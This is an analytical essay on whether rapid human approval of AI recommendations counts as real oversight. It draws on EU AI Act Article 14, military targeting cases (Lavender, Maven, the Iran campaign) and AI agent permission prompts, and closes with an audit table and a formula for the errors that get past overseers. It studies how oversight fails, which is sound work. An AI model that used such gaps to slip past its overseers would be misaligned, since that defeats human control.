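Suppose the old version of an advisor gives wrong advice in 100 of 1,000 cases, all of a type where experts have learned to distrust it, and the experts reject 70% of that wrong advice. The new version corrects 60 of these errors but makes 30 new ones in cases where the old version was reliable. The experts reject only 20% of the new errors.

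| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor's accuracy | 90% | 93% |
| Errors of the familiar kind | 100 | 40 |
| Errors of a new kind | 0 | 30 |
| Errors the experts accept | 30 | 12 + 24 = 36 |

The advisor now makes 30% fewer errors, and the experts accept 20% more of those that remain. They may also keep rejecting its advice in the 60 cases it now gets right.

Before an update, a service should run its stored cases through both versions and pull out every case that the old one got right and the new one gets wrong. If those cases have something in common, the trainer can add it to the drills. Otherwise, the experts have no pattern to learn, and the service has to decide whether the gain elsewhere is worth the new errors. It also helps to update on announced dates, a few times a year, and to bar the supplier by contract from changing the model in between. Any track record on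 the display, such as "good route on 31 of 50 past days", belongs to the old version, so the service has to recalculate it from the stored cases or remove it.

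## Judging whether human oversight is real when approval takes seconds

Lawmakers also need experts to be able to catch an advisor's mistakes, because many laws allow AI in dangerous work only if a person oversees it. The overseer is supposed to prevent harm the system would otherwise cause. When an officer approves a recommendation in four seconds, the log looks the same whether she checked it or just pressed the button.

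### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets out this duty for high-risk systems, a legal category that includes software for triaging emergency patients and dispatching fire crews. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and so prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able to do five things:

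- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The article sets no minimum review time and no minimum catch rate for errors planted to test reviewers. It requires the provider to make oversight possible, so a system could comply on paper while its overseers approve everything. The law leaves open how to test for compliance, which is the subject of *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

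These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. The Act does not cover systems that armed forces use only for military purposes.

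### Four conditions for effective oversight

Article 14 uses the word "effectively" without defining it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, based on what a person needs to reduce a risk.

- Causal power: the person can change the outcome. A broken stop button gives only a "pseudo-option", and so does an override that the organisation ignores by default.
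- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, the system and the possible remedies to see a risk and act on it. This knowledge does not have to be perfect.
- Self-control: the person can choose an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove this ability, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk. A hiring manager who must both fill a post with the best candidate and look out for unfairness may have conflicting aims.

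Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree. They argue that the first three conditions make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so an organisation that withholds them cannot fairly blame the person who clicked "approve". In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. This gives the argument some support.

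A short deadline mainly threatens epistemic access, because a few seconds may not be enough to take in the facts. In extreme cases, such as an override available for only a split second, it also removes causal power. But Sterz and colleagues do not think speed rules out oversight. They describe a worker who sees that a factory robot is about to injure someone and slams the stop button by reflex. They count this as a real decision, though they accept that others might not.

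### Whether recognition can count as assessment

The case against rapid approval has three premises:

1. Overseeing a recommendation requires assessing it.
2. Assessing it requires deliberation, meaning a conscious weighing of reasons for and against.
3. An expert who approves in seconds has no time to deliberate.

If all three are true, approval in seconds is not oversight.

The first premise is sound, because people can oversee a system without assessing each recommendation, for example by reviewing its results every month and changing its settings. But then the protection comes from the monthly review, not the approvals.

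Whether the third is true depends on what sets the deadline. A pilot 20 seconds from a collision has no more time, whatever the airline does. An analyst working through a queue has as much time as the organisation provides:

reviewers needed = decisions per hour × seconds per review / 3,600

Reviewing 200 decisions an hour at 90 seconds each takes five people. If an organisation employs only one reviewer, understaffing leaves that person 18 seconds per decision.

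Research on expert decisions contradicts the second premise. The officer in the house with the hidden basement fire got his crew out in time without weighing any reasons. An expert can check advice the same way. If she already has a first answer, she notices conflicting advice at once, and matching advice needs little further thought.

This reply works only under Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, dependable cues and practice with clear feedback. The expert must also have formed her first answer from the situation. If the advice came first and shaped her reading, she is comparing it with a judgment it already influenced.

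When experts decide by recognition, they leave no reasons for anyone to examine later. This is a real drawback, because oversight is partly meant to ensure that someone can answer for the decision. An organisation can reduce the problem by testing how often the expert catches wrong advice and keeping a record of the results. That record is probably better evidence than reasons written afterwards, since experts are often mistaken about the cues they used.

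### What experts do not learn about their advisor

The larger difficulty is that experts get feedback about fires and patients but little about how the advisor fails. If an officer consults an advisor 100 times a year and it is wrong 5% of the time, it makes about five errors a year, some of which never come to light. That is too few for her to learn to recognize its errors.

Her skill therefore protects her against advice that does not fit what she sees, but does little against advice that would be right if the situation were as it appeared. Most competent officers would have approved an advisor's recommendation to attack the kitchen fire from inside, because the basement was hidden from them as well.

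Face recognition is an extreme case because the software's wrong matches are people who resemble the person the police want, so comparing the two faces is a weak check. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) cites a study of live face recognition in London in which police judged the computer's matches correct at three times the true rate.

The opposite mistake is to reject advice that is correct but looks strange. In four of the studies that Campagner and colleagues collected, clinicians rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted them. Green reports a similar problem in American courts, where judges often override recommendations to release defendants. He cites evidence that these overrides raise detention rates and fall more heavily on Black defendants.

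Experts sometimes catch an algorithm's errors. Green also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many mistakes made by a tool that scores the risk to children. So recognition can be a form of oversight, but an organisation has to measure how well it works for each AI advisor.

### Slowing down, certifying, or limiting the advice

One proposal for making oversight real is to slow the decision down. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that a fast process must keep a step that forces someone to check that the data are current. Sterz and colleagues discuss a related idea, which is to have people judge a case before they see the AI's output. Extra time is valuable when people were hurrying to clear a queue, but at a fire the delay may kill people. Extra time also does not supply missing facts.

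Another proposal is to certify the people who approve. EU law comes closest to this in its rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

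If two checkers each catch half the errors independently, together they will catch three quarters. In practice they will catch fewer, because a lookalike that fools one will often fool the other. A certificate has to cover the advisor's errors as well as the job itself, and it has to lapse when the advisor changes or the expert's skill fades.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants control to come earlier, through limits set on a system before anyone uses it. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on using autonomous weapons where their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It also proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that the presence of a person would trigger.

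It would also restrict them to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects become targets only through their use, which can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but goes back to carrying civilians before the strike.

The same approach suits advisors. A fire service could bar its system from recommending "stay inside" for any type of building on which it has no tested record. Such a limit works even when the commander is too busy to check the advice. But whoever writes the limit has to foresee the danger, and the limit will sometimes block good advice in an unusual case.

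Green's criticism applies to any of these proposals that becomes a formality. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and similar documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He concluded that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect, so the policies create a "false sense of security". They also let vendors and agencies blame errors on the junior staff who approve the output.

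The word "solely" also creates a loophole, because even a token human approval can take a decision outside the rule. Green proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

Green's evidence mostly predates current AI and comes largely from predictive tools in public administration. Even an overseer who catches half of an advisor's errors prevents harm. The danger Green identifies arises when an agency counts on the overseer to catch nearly everything and therefore adopts a worse system or drops other safeguards. He demands evidence before adoption, which addresses that danger directly.

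Which proposal should come first depends on what sets the deadline. If a queue sets it, the organisation should start by adding reviewers or cutting the number of decisions. If the event sets it, as in a fire, the deadline can't be extended, so safety depends on limits agreed beforehand and on testing the people who approve.

### Targeting support in Gaza and Iran

The best-known report of approval in seconds is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in the Gaza war to mark people as suspected militants. According to Fortune (2024), the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics they matched, and its list reportedly held as many as 37,000 people at one point. Intelligence officers said it was about 90% accurate. One source quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) normally spent about "20 seconds"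 on each target, just long enough to check that the target was male.

Common Dreams quotes the officer at more length as saying that staff checked the machine's work at first but later came to rely on it, that he handled dozens of targets a day, and that he had "zero added value as a human". Sterz and colleagues describe the same pattern as "learned carelessness", in which a long run without bad consequences teaches people to stop checking.

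These sources are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their account. The Israeli military disputed it and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) focuses on whether anyone analysed and vetted the targets between the machine's initial screening and a strike.

If the officers' account is accurate, this was not oversight in any useful sense. If the 90% figure is the share of correct names, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list did not belong there. Checking for a male voice would have removed only the women and some of the children among them. The officers probably recognised male voices quickly and well, but a male voice did not show whether the man was a fighter. Officers would also seldom have learned afterwards whether a target had been a fighter, so experience could not have made their approvals more reliable. The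 number of approvals did not force the pace, since sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes of a working day.

The US military uses the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data, highlights possible targets and passes requests up the chain of command. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, as saying in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision, while AI cuts work that took hours or days to seconds. He was describing the whole process and did not say how long a single review takes.

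The Army's goals give a rough idea of how much time each decision might get. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a targeting cell of about 20 people that matched the performance of a cell with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Army leaders hoped that firing units could make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If one cell of 20 did all the work and everyone in it only made decisions, each decision would get 72 seconds. If five of the 20 made the decisions, each decision would get 18 seconds. Some dismissals need less time than that, but a decision to strike may need far more.

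The US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, has tested the process in war. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* cites Central Command figures of 1,000 targets struck on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April 2026. The first-day figure averages one target every 86 seconds, but this doesn't show how long reviewers spent on each target, because planners had probably chosen many of them in advance.

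During the campaign, a US strike hit a girls' school. According to the RUSI commentary, the military's preliminary findings indicate that the targeting data were about nine years out of date. The building had once been part of a neighbouring military compound.

Commentators disagree about the role of speed. Defense One (2026) concludes that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate the steps. The RUSI commentary contrasts the campaign with an earlier operation, Midnight Hammer, in which planners confirmed every pairing of weapon and target beforehand. Global Security Review's *Why the first AI war is still a human struggle* instead blames flawed intelligence, and says people did validate the strike with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews.

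If Global Security Review is right, the case reflects worse on human approval, because the reviewers looked and still missed the error. More time would have helped only if they had used it to seek newer information. On either account, a rule that blocked any target whose record nobody had confirmed recently would have addressed the problem.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's AI targeting reduced harm or improved accuracy. The rise in deaths does not by itself show that the software was at fault, since a military that finds targets faster may also strike more of them. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

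### The Geneva decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The conference left open whether the rules will be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia.

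*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft for negotiators, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States read such phrases differently. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to judgement and control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use. The ICRC regretted that the 2026 draft had lost the restriction to objects that are military by nature.

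The talks concern weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, so they may not cover systems like Lavender and Maven. A system whose user approves each target probably falls outside that description, even if the approval takes 20 seconds. Green found the same loophole in laws about "solely" automated decisions, where the stakes are lower. To close it, the experts would have to define what a person must do for an approval to count as intervention.

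### Approving the actions of AI agents

People who use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages) face a less lethal version of the problem, since many agents ask permission before they act. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approved 93% of these requests.

A 93% approval rate cannot show whether the approvals were oversight. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, two of them harmful, and the user refuses 70. The refusals could include both harmful requests or neither, and the approval rate would be the same. Distinguishing these cases requires a test with seeded errors, in this case harmful requests planted on purpose.

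Programmers can judge some requests well by recognition, such as a command they have run thousands of times, because they know what it does and see the result within seconds. Recognition is unreliable for a long script that the agent wrote itself, or for a step that is harmful only because of the steps before it. Some damage, such as a leaked password, may not appear for weeks, so programmers get no quick feedback on it.

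Users seem to move away from step-by-step approval as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often. The figures don't show whether they had learned where the agent goes wrong or had tired of the prompts and stepped in when they noticed trouble.

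Limits set in advance protect better than attention to each prompt. An agent that works on a copy of a database cannot delete the original, whether or not anyone reads the request. Limits also leave more time for the remaining requests. A person who gives five seconds to each of 200 requests a day spends about 17 minutes on them. If limits make 190 of those requests unnecessary, the person can spend 100 seconds on each of the other ten in the same time. Those ten should be requests for actions that nobody can undo.

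### Evidence an inspector could demand

The table lists records and tests an inspector can use to judge whether human oversight is real. They would show more than a policy that promises a human in the loop or the sight of someone clicking "approve", neither of which reveals much. The table applies to a hospital, a fire service or a company running AI agents, and its second column gives findings that should count against a claim of real oversight.

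| Evidence to demand | Finding that counts against the claim |
|---|---|
| What sets the time limit for each kind of decision | A queue or an output target sets it, and nobody has tried adding reviewers |
| A test with seeded errors, at working speed, on the present staff and the present version of the advisor | There is no test, or its errors were too absurd for anyone to miss |
| The share of right advice that the same people rejected in that test | They caught the errors by refusing nearly everything |
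| The time each approval took, beside the time needed to read the material | Many approvals were quicker than reading |
| The facts on the overseer's screen, with their source and date | All of them come from the advisor, or nobody has confirmed them for years |
| How often the expert had reached a first answer before the advice appeared | The advice always comes first, although there is time for an answer |
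| How many outcomes each overseer learned last year for this kind of case | None, or only whether the overseer had agreed with the system |
| A timed demonstration of the override and the stop control | Using them takes longer than the decision allows, or managers routinely reverse the override |
| What an overseer has to do after refusing advice, and after accepting it | Only a refusal requires a report |
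| Written limits on what the system may recommend, and a log of what they blocked | There are no limits, or users can switch them off without a second person |

The row on reports comes from a warning by Sterz and colleagues. Holding overseers accountable can keep them attentive, but if they must justify every override, they may approve advice they know is wrong.

Fast approvals alone should not fail an organisation. A collision-avoidance command gives a pilot seconds, and it works through narrow limits, long testing and training. An organisation with fast approvals and no test of its overseers is in a different position. The errors that get past an overseer are:

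errors that remain = advisor's error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If an advisor is wrong in 5% of cases and its overseers catch 60% of those errors, errors remain in 2% of cases, plus any the overseers introduce by rejecting right advice. If nobody has tested how many errors the overseers catch, the inspector should assume they catch none. The organisation should then use the system for that decision only if it would be safe at its full 5% error rate with nobody checking it.
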